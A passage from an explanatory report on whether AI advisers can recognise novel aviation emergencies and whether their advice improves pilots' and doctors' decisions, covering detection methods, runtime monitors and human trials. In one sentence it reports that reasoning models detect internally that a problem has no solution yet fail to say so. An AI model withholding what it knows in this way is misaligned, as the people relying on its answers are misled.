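where **Σ** records how much each reading varies and which readings rise and fall together. Suppose a model has two inputs, engine thrust and fuel flow, with a correlation of 0.95. If both are two standard deviations above average, *D* is about 2. If thrust is two standard deviations above average and fuel flow is two below, *D* is about 12.6, even though each reading is within its familiar range. The distance therefore catches some odd combinations that would pass a check on one parameter at a time.

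With camera images, the distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, so engineers usually measure the distance between features that the model computes internally. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a model learns only the features that help with its own task. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Because the network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, the distance score rated a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

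Another approach uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score *z* for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

If the possible answers are an engine fault, a fuel leak and a sensor fault, with scores of 5, 1 and 0, the model gives the engine fault a probability of 98%. The probabilities across the listed answers always add up to 100%, so the model cannot output "none of these". Li and colleagues tested confidence scores on 14 image models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. A familiar image can also produce low confidence if it contains several objects, because more than one label fits.

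The last of these approaches trains several models separately and measures how much they disagree. If *M* models predict values *y*₁ to *y*_M with average *ȳ*, the spread is

*s* = √[Σ(*y*ₘ − *ȳ*)² / *M*]

Five models that predict stopping distances between 1,640 and 1,660 metres might have a standard deviation of 6 metres. If their predictions run from 1,500 to 2,300 metres in equal steps, the standard deviation is 283 metres, and a pilot has good reason to distrust the average. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes such ensembles of models as the de facto gold standard.

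However, the models may agree and all be wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests ensembles on engineering simulations, notes that measuring disagreement does not explicitly compare a case with the training data, so it detects unfamiliar cases only if the models happen to respond differently to them. Li and colleagues add that more data from familiar cases can make the problem worse, because the models then settle on nearly the same solution and stop disagreeing even about unfamiliar cases.

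### Abstaining below a threshold

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the best rule for setting this threshold back to Chow's work in 1970. The rule weighs the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer. If wrong advice is 20 times as harmful as no advice, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%.

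Engineers judge such a system by its coverage and selective risk, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which equals the error rate if every error counts the same. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv had an image classifier label only the 60% of images on which it was most confident, and the correct label was missing from its five best guesses on just 2% of them.

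A diversion adviser with 60% coverage would give no advice in two emergencies out of five, quite possibly the ones in which the crew most wants help. That might be acceptable if the advice it did give were reliable. But Chow's rule depends on a good estimate of the chance of error, and a model's confidence is a poor estimate when the case is unlike its training data.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

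Conformal prediction sets a margin of error from past mistakes, and its guarantee does not depend on how the model works. An engineer takes *N* past cases that the model did not train on, calculates the error on each, and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate *ε*, the margin is the error at position

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The error on the next case will be no larger than this margin with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. With 999 past landings and a miss rate of 5%, *k* is 950. If the 950th error is 180 metres, the software adds 180 metres to each predicted stopping distance, and the aircraft will stop within the total at least 95% of the time.

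The proof needs the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses the method to decide when to warn a test crew, gives the reason: if the new case is drawn from the same pool as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A novel emergency comes from outside that pool, so the proof does not cover it.

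Even for familiar flights, the 95% is an average, so it can hold even if the margin is too short on every landing with an anti-skid fault. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee also fails if the mix of diagnoses changes. The equivalent in aviation would be a fleet that starts to have more brake faults.

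The loss can be severe. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that the set of possible diagnoses given for each patient should include the true one for 90% of patients. Four of the five models met the target on patients from the original data set, but all five fell below 25% on patients from a different source.

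Conformal prediction can also turn any strangeness score into an alarm. If the engineer sets the threshold at the top 0.1% of scores from familiar flights, about 0.1% of future familiar flights will trigger a false alarm. However, the method does not guarantee how many novel flights will trigger the alarm.

### Equally good models that diverge

A test on familiar data may not distinguish between models that would behave differently in unfamiliar situations. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process "underspecified" if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere.

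Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs the copies scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' scores on the ordinary photographs were almost no help in predicting which of them would do best on the pixelated ones.

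Copies of the same model can also differ in how accurate their confidence is. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, and compared two of them. The probabilities from both were about equally accurate on the four types of camera in the training data, but on a fifth type they were inaccurate in markedly different ways.

Two copies of a diversion adviser could therefore pass the same certification test and then rank the runways differently in the smoke emergency, and the test would not have shown the developer which copy to install. Fortunately, an ensemble is designed to detect such differences. Pairs of the 50 classifiers disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of images from a harder collection with unusual settings and viewpoints.

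### Formal limits on detection

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that an algorithm that sees only familiar data cannot, in general, learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. If a worn brake sensor and a hidden fire can produce the same readings, no calculation on those readings can tell them apart, however much training data there is. Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for some settings without overlap, and concluded that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

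Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They show that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar case lies more than a known distance *τ* from all possible familiar ones. The system can then use a simple rule: accept a new case only if it is within *τ* of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar case, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. If the two groups do not overlap but no gap between them is guaranteed, detection may be impossible because a finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries.

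The theorems show that a detector's success depends on an assumption about what unfamiliar cases look like, so a particular detector may still work. The assumption of a gap seems reasonable for camera images of an ash-covered runway. It seems doubtful for the smoke emergency, where the aircraft's data could match those of a flight with two unrelated minor faults.

### One real alarm in a hundred

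Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 flight in 100,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 99% of these flights while raising false alarms on 0.1% of the others. In ten million flights, it would catch 99 of the 100 novel ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

In general, if *p* is the share of flights that are novel, *s* the share of these that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate,

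P(novel, given an alarm) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Catching more of the novel flights would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, because *s* is already close to 1. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 1 flight in 100,000. That is hard for software that checks the data every second. It makes 7,200 checks on a two-hour flight, so if the checks were independent, even the original rate of 0.1% per flight would allow only one false alarm in about 7 million checks.

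Over a career of 15,000 flights, a pilot would get about 15 false alarms from the original detector and have roughly an 86% chance of never getting a real one. Such a pilot would learn from experience that the alarm means nothing. Cargo smoke detectors in the 1990s had an even higher ratio of false alarms to real ones. The absence of an alarm could also mislead crews if they came to treat it as confirmation that the software could handle the situation.

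Despite this calculation, an alarm can still be useful because it raises the chance that the flight is novel about a thousandfold. That may be enough to justify a minor response, such as withdrawing the software's ranking of airports and showing the raw distances. A false alarm would then do little harm, whereas one that forced a diversion would be intolerable.

The other reason is that the detector does not have to watch every flight. If it starts only after a crew has two unexplained faults, perhaps 1 case in 100 is novel, and 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real. But flights with faults look stranger than normal ones, so the false-alarm rate would probably rise too. If it rose to 5%, only about 17% of the alarms would be real.

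### Results from aviation

The most informative aviation test so far concerns cameras that find the runway during landing. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small image model and added three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft was inside the declared approach path. The second checked whether the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The third compared the model's internal values with those from its earlier correct detections.

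The model was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 test images. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected many images on which the model was right. The table below is calculated from the rates that Dario and colleagues report.

| Monitors in use | Images accepted | Share of accepted images with an error | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | – |
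| Approach path | 80% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 81% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal values | 89% | 18% | 38% |
| All three | 59% | 18% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would score 20% in the last column. The first two monitors are barely better than random rejection at finding errors. Together, the three monitors reject two images in five and reduce the error rate among the rest from 20% to 18%. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

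This is a harsh way to judge the first two monitors, since they are meant to reject unfamiliar images, not wrong answers. They should reject an image from outside the declared approach path even if the model reads it correctly. The model was also small, and the researchers counted a detection as correct only if it matched the runway closely. Still, the result shows that whether an image is unfamiliar is only loosely related to whether the model misreads it.

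In *LARD 2.0* (2026), which uses a larger set of runway images, a model trained only on approaches inside the declared limits still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways just outside them. A model trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on runway images from four other sources.

When Dario and colleagues deliberately damaged the images, the monitor of image properties did much better, but only on damage it could measure. With heavy visual noise, it rejected every image and so caught every error. With medium frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors. The monitor can therefore miss even plainly unusual inputs if they differ in a property that nobody chose to measure.

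Conformal prediction can meet its target on runway images when the images used to calibrate it match the conditions in use. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used it to enlarge the box that a model draws around the runway, so that the box would contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. The enlarged boxes did so 74–77% of the time and were 11–16% longer on each side. A 70% target is far too low for landing an aircraft, and a stricter one would need larger boxes. Zouzou and colleagues warn that the guarantee relies on the match between calibration images and conditions in use.

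A landing system can also check its measurements against one another, as satellite navigation receivers do. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this check to the measured positions of the runway's corners. The check became less effective as the errors in those positions became more correlated. If a bent camera mount, for example, shifts every corner the same way, the measurements can agree and still be wrong.

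Research on flight data mostly tries to detect problems that experts have already identified. *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation* (2026) tests a detector on flight-recorder data from final approaches, where the labelled anomalies are late flaps and deviations in path or speed. The detector does not use the labels in training, but a good score on late flaps is weak evidence that it would detect events no analyst has thought of. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) reports catching 94% of anomalies across six types of simulated fault, with a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If those rates applied per flight and 1 flight in 100,000 were novel, about 1 alarm in 2,500 would come from a novel flight. The tests also did not cover several types of fault at once, which is the situation that most worries pilots.

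In air traffic control, *FlowATC* (2026) predicts where an aircraft will go by generating 20 possible paths. The paths stay close together when the aircraft is flying straight and spread out before an approach turn, because the model cannot predict exactly when the turn will begin. A controller could use that spread to judge the risk of a conflict. But the spread reflects uncertainty about ordinary traffic. If a pilot is about to do something no aircraft in the data has done, the paths might still be close together, indicating high confidence.

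### Language models as judges of themselves and of odd scenes

Language models might be better at recognising when the meaning of a situation has changed, because they can draw on knowledge from outside the aircraft's data. Robotics researchers already use them this way. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), a model lists possible hazards in a given place, such as a nearby person or a high temperature. The robot then treats a scene as unsafe if its description is close enough in meaning to a listed hazard. The system could tell a ladder from a ladder with a worker on it, without having seen an accident with either. A cockpit assistant could assess a smell this way only after the crew had reported it.

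Other monitors track what the robot does. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines a check for erratic movement with a vision-language model (one that handles images as well as text) to judge whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel learned only from successful runs and a description of the task, but it detected over 97% of failures of kinds it had not seen before. This is encouraging for cases where the input looks normal. However, a monitor can detect that a robot has failed to pick up a cup, whereas a flight to the wrong airport may show no sign of a problem until the smoke gets worse.

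These monitors can also be used outside their own training. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tested a vision-language monitor against other methods on 300 robot runs in a building that was new to them. The vision-language monitor did best, but every method did worse than before.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether language models abstain when a question has no answer. Its 20 sets of questions include some that lack information, rest on a false premise or leave the user's intention unclear. Leading models were poor at abstaining on most of the sets, and larger models were no better. Training in step-by-step reasoning made the models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier and were far less capable than today's.

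More recent work suggests that the problem lies partly in training, not only in ability. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but often fail to report this in their output. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models abstain more appropriately when their training rewards efficient reasoning. If training is part of the problem, developers can probably improve abstention a good deal without waiting for a more capable model.

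Some of the test questions are school maths problems with a necessary fact removed, and a careful reader can tell from the text that something is missing. The aircraft's data in the smoke emergency contain no such gap, so a model that received only those data would have no particular reason to ask about a smell. It could still routinely ask what the crew can see, hear and smell.

Language models can also help when goals are unclear, by showing the captain how heavily the risk of fire must be weighed against the risk of a runway overrun before a different airport becomes the better choice. This works only if a person or the model has identified which goals conflict.

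### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing test would first freeze the adviser and its detector. Accident investigators and airline pilots who had seen neither the software nor its training data would then write emergencies for a full flight simulator. Some scenarios would come in pairs with identical aircraft data, but the crew would report a smell in only one, to test cases where the same data can mean different things. Other pairs would test unclear goals by differing only in whether the best airport depends on how one weighs the risks. The detector would pass a scenario only if it raised the alarm while the crew could still act on it and, for pairs, raised no alarm on the ordinary one.

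Testing how well the system detects such situations takes a manageable amount of data. If the detector missed none of 300 scenarios, its miss rate on scenarios of that kind would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Measuring the false alarm rate takes far more data, but airlines have it. The developer could run the detector on recordings of 300,000 normal flights, and if it raised no false alarms, the rate would be below about 1 in 100,000 flights.

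Tests should also compare the detector with crews working without it, and with a crude rule such as sounding an alarm whenever two unrelated faults appear within ten minutes. If the detector does no better than the crude rule, it adds cost and little benefit.

Passing the test would not prove that the software can recognise every novel case, because the scenarios would include only what their writers could imagine. Failing it would be more conclusive. A detector that caught unusual data but missed most of the paired scenarios might still be good enough for a landing camera, but an airline could not rely on it to decide when a diversion needs the captain's judgement.

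## Whether AI advice improves pilots' decisions in emergencies

An AI adviser is worth installing only if pilots make better decisions with it than without it, even if it can detect when a situation is beyond its limits. Testing the software alone can't establish this. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, found that people who consulted language models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. Standard tests of the models' medical knowledge had not predicted these failures. Finding out whether AI advice helps pilots requires experiments with pilots, and there have been few.

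### An assistant that draws on past accidents

*A Pilot Study*, a 2025 workshop paper by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 23 volunteer pilots each flew a simulator with one of two assistants. Eleven pilots had a voice-operated language model, Claude 3 Opus, which could search the aircraft's manuals, runway information and videos about flying, and spoke only when a pilot asked it something. The others had LISA, a system the researchers had built. LISA reads the flight data, compares the situation with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and gives short warnings without being asked.

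Both scenarios took place at Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a 39°C day in a fully loaded single-engine Beech G36. In the first, the engine turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and pilots passed only by rejecting the take-off. In the second, the engine was sound, but the wind favoured a runway that led uphill towards a box canyon. The safer choice was to take off in the other direction with the flaps up. Pilots passed this scenario if they reached 14,500 feet within two attempts.

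Every pilot with the language model failed the first scenario by taking off, and then crashed. Eighty percent of the pilots with LISA passed. In the second scenario, 4 of the 11 pilots with the language model (36%) reached 14,500 feet, compared with all of the pilots with LISA.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the second scenario, even with so few pilots. The paper reports only on pilots who agreed to fly, and 80% would fit a LISA group of ten. With ten pilots, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

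The cause of the gap is much harder to determine. LISA had live flight data, gave short messages without being asked and drew on accident reports, and the trial can't separate the effects of these advantages. The trial also had no group without an assistant, but nine of the eleven pilots in the language-model group stopped using theirs in the second scenario because it had frustrated them in the first. The second scenario therefore mostly compared LISA with no help, so it is fairly good evidence that timely warnings help but weak evidence about advice from language models.

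The two pilots who consulted the language model received wrong advice about the flaps, based on the assumption that extending them slightly would improve the take-off. This is true of most training aircraft but not of the G36. Both pilots crashed, and according to the paper's abstract, the model "led directly" to this. But they might have crashed anyway, since five of the nine pilots who didn't consult it also crashed, and most pilots already held the same mistaken belief about flaps. The advice did stop one pilot from worrying about the flaps when he or she had been right to be unsure.

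Claude 3 Opus is far weaker than current models, but Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of error in mid-2026 models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of attempts on emergencies where general flying knowledge tends to conflict with the aircraft's handbook, and in 80% on a comparison set that was equally hard for the weakest models. The mid-2026 models had no handbook to consult, whereas Claude 3 Opus could search one and still got the flaps wrong.

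### Flight tests still without results

The Stanford laboratory that built LeRAAT, the cockpit assistant described earlier, has since tested an assistant in a real aircraft. Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* describes how 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two custom scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant ran on an iPad and searched manuals and checklists. The researchers wanted to measure the pilots' workload, their decision-making and how well they diagnosed hard-to-interpret failures.

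This study could become the best evidence available, because it compares real flights with and without AI. However, the researchers were still analysing the results in early 2026, and no paper seems to have appeared by the start of December. When one does, the order of the flights will be worth checking, because practice alone could make the assistant look useful if most pilots flew with it second. The pilots were test pilot students, according to FlightGlobal, so they may have been more critical of new equipment than an airline crew would be. FlightGlobal also reports that the team tried cascading failures only in the simulator, because they were too dangerous to attempt in flight.

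European projects have also run trials. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes simulator flights in which researchers tracked pilots' eye movements and recorded their strategic decisions while an assistant called AIR-DA supported them. It describes the results as still to come. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* covers simulated drowsiness, pilot incapacitation and passenger illness. Designers foresaw all of these situations, and the assistant was partly meant to relieve the pilot of tasks such as suggesting a diversion or calling air traffic control.

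### Two studies in which no pilot used the advice

In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure*, De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave six written dilemmas to 36 professional pilots, 36 non-pilots, and a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The table shows who took the risky option.

| Risky option | Pilots | Lay people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the weather radar | 0% | 22% | Yes |
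| Risk 20 people already rescued to try to save 30 more | 0% | 18% | Yes |
| Gamble instead of accepting certain deaths | 100% | 65% | Yes |
| Proceed despite a risk of serious failure | 0% | 31% | Yes |
| Stay on course through a storm | 0% | 47% | Yes |
| Gamble instead of accepting certain rescues | 43% | 47% | No |

In the rescue dilemma, turning back saves the 20 people on board, while trying to save 30 more has a 50% chance of losing everyone. The attempt saves 25 people on average, and the model chose it, but no pilot did. De Morais and colleagues think the pilots put their duty to the people on board first, whereas the model maximised the expected number of survivors. An AI adviser could therefore calculate correctly and still recommend something that no pilot in the study would do.

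The study is weak evidence about AI in general. It tested one model with about three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and one model's answers can't show how other models would answer. The study also doesn't show how pilots would respond to the advice. A pilot who would never switch off the radar might ignore it.

*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* has a similar gap. The researchers asked professional pilots which airports they would prefer in various emergencies, and expanded the answers into 7,140 labelled scenarios. They then trained three models to predict the labels. The best model, which uses readable if-then rules, was right 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a neural network. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an adviser that pilots can inspect.

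But "right" here means matching a label that a scoring formula derived from pilots' stated preferences. The model could match every label and still repeat any mistake the pilots shared. It would also have no basis for departing from those preferences in an emergency the survey's designers hadn't imagined. The study did not test whether pilots who saw the ranking would make better choices.

### Better workload, more errors

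*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied pilots using an AI guidance system, though not in an emergency. Eight pilots worked through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. Sensors on the forehead estimated their mental workload, and a language model used the estimates to decide whether to guide them with text, speech or a virtual hand pointing at the next switch. For comparison, each pilot also did the task with only the paper checklist and error alerts, and separately with guidance in a randomly chosen form.

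With the adaptive guidance, the pilots' working memory was more often in the range that Wen and colleagues considered optimal, but the pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the checklist alone. The researchers suggest that pilots concentrated less when they had guidance to rely on. Pilots also made no fewer errors with adaptive guidance than with random guidance. The abstract mentions shorter completion times, but the difference was not statistically significant.

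Pilots nevertheless praised the system, and one called it "incredibly helpful" for correcting mistakes. The trial had only eight participants, so the error result could easily change in a larger one. It is still a good reason not to treat pilots' approval, or a comfortable workload, as proof of better decisions.

### How far these trials tested novelty

None of the published results comes from an underspecified emergency that pilots actually had to handle. The Telluride scenarios come closest in difficulty, but the available information was enough to determine what to do. The tachometer showed the loss of power, and the 419-page handbook gave the flap setting. Arnold and colleagues call the solution trivial for a pilot with the right information. Their trial shows that pilots miss important facts and that software can point them out in time, but it doesn't show that software can help when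 nobody has the answer.

Rebuilding known accidents creates a second problem. The two scenarios mirror accidents investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and LISA bases its reasoning on NTSB reports. Arnold and colleagues don't say whether they removed the reports on those two accidents. If they didn't, LISA had access to the findings on the same accidents used to test it. Access to old reports would be acceptable in service, but in this test it would mean that the 80% and 100% pass rates can't be assumed to hold for an accident that hasn't happened yet.

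Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their training data may include almost any public document. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen the handbooks behind the test emergencies. They argue fairly that knowing a procedure differs from carrying it out step by step, but this doesn't make the emergencies new to the models. Pilots can also have prior knowledge of test scenarios, since they study famous accidents in training. Arnold and colleagues told their pilots in advance that the scenarios came from real accidents.

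Aviation studies could use unpublished cases to reduce the risk that the AI has already seen them in training. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* took this precaution by using unreleased hospital admission records. Airlines hold many internal incident reports that could serve the same purpose, and researchers could also combine faults in ways that no report describes.

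Experimenters usually have to know the right answer to mark the test, which tends to exclude cases where reasonable captains would disagree. This problem is harder to fix than contamination. In the smoke emergency used throughout this discussion, for example, the crew doesn't know whether a fire is spreading or whether the anti-skid works, and the better runway depends on both.

Researchers could solve this by leaving these facts open and marking the crew's decision against every possibility. Specialists would agree beforehand on the possible hidden causes and their rough probabilities. After the session, a computer would replay the decision under each cause and calculate how often it led to a fire in the air or a runway overrun. A crew could then get a good mark for a sensible decision even if it would have ended badly under some causes. The specialists' probabilities would be partly guesswork,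 and researchers would need to report fires and overruns separately, because combining them would require weighing one against the other, which is the captain's job.

### When a person with AI does worse than one of them alone

Advice can help people and still leave them performing worse than the software would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly outside aviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

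When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

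An update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, and nearly all of its studies are new. The team used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments measure the AI alone. The studies also vary enormously, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one.

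These averages are not enough to justify leaving the pilot out, because the experiments mostly use tasks with known answers, on which software can show its strength. The experiments also don't establish that advice helps in unforeseen emergencies, where people may be stronger than software, because they compare people and AI over whole tasks, not case by case. An adviser might be better than pilots at 99 ordinary diversions and worse at the hundredth, and pilots who had learned how much to trust it from the 99 might then trust it too much.

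### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have taken part in more and larger trials than pilots, and several of those trials measured what happens when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

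Such figures can show how reliable an adviser needs to be. Let *c* be a person's accuracy with correct advice, *w* the accuracy with wrong advice and *p* the accuracy with none. If the advice is right in a share *r* of cases, it helps on average when

*r* > (*p* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

If we assume the very experienced readers would score 75% unaided, the advice would have to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy. An adviser that was right in 95% of familiar cases would raise their accuracy in those cases to about 80%, but if it were right in only half of unfamiliar cases, it would lower their accuracy there to 64%. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the first ten suggestions the readers received were all correct, to build trust.

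Training doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received deliberately flawed advice on three of the six cases. Their diagnostic scores over all six cases were 14 percentage points lower than the other half's. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

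The nearest medical parallel to a cockpit assistant is a system that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses during it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 doctors in 260 simulated consultations. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system, and doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant look better.

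When the assistant was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses agreed with its suggestion, compared with 38.8% when the suggestion was hidden from them. The difference was not statistically significant. Agreement with a wrong suggestion doesn't by itself show serious over-reliance, because people and software often make the same mistake independently. The Telluride crashes raise the same issue.

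Decisions that appear better may not lead to better outcomes either. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians in Kenya made fewer clinical errors when a language model checked their work, but found no significant difference in what patients reported. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a randomised trial at the same network of clinics, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans improved with AI. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

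Experts there reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed fewer than 20%. The experts judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow the alerts were unjustified. Most of the mistakes must therefore have involved good advice that clinicians ignored or followed only in part, rather than over-reliance on the model.

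Simple warnings have a better record. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 15,965 patients in which an AI read heart traces and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Like LISA, this system gave specific warnings without being asked. Doctors still had to work out what to do.

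### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would put two-pilot airline crews in a full flight simulator and randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first would have today's equipment, the second would also have a fast search tool for the manuals, and the third would have today's equipment plus a current AI assistant with the same manuals. The second group is needed to tell whether the assistant's reasoning helped or only its speed in finding the right page. Researchers should also record what the assistant would have decided alone.

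As in the detector test proposed earlier, outsiders should write the scenarios for a frozen version of the software and keep them unpublished. Some should be ordinary emergencies with a good checklist, to show whether software that helps in new situations leads to worse decisions in familiar ones. Several crews should fly each new scenario, because a model's advice varies from one attempt to the next. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, 31% of model-task pairs produced both successes and failures over three attempts. Assessors would mark the decisions without knowing which equipment the crew had.

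The number of crews depends on the size of the effect. To detect a rise in good decisions from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

flights. For a rise from 60% to 75%, that is about 150. If each crew flies four new scenarios, their results will resemble one another, and a moderate correlation of 0.2 raises the requirement to about 240 flights, or 60 crews. Three groups would need 360 pilots. That is 15 times as many as flew the Learjet, but airline pilots already visit simulators regularly for training and checks, and the trial could use some of those sessions.

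Using routine sessions would also make the emergencies more of a surprise. Pilots who volunteer to test an AI in an emergency are already looking for the fault, and are probably more prepared to question the advice than a tired crew six hours into a night flight.

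## How well pilots judge when procedures do not fit

Any test of AI advice has to compare it with how well crews decide without it. Pilots' associations say that people are the better resource when something unforeseen happens, but they offer no data. The evidence consists of a few well-investigated flights, some simulator experiments and an attempt by NASA to count the problems that crews deal with on ordinary flights.

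### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese about a minute and a half after taking off from LaGuardia airport in New York. Each engine took in at least two birds weighing about 8 pounds, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

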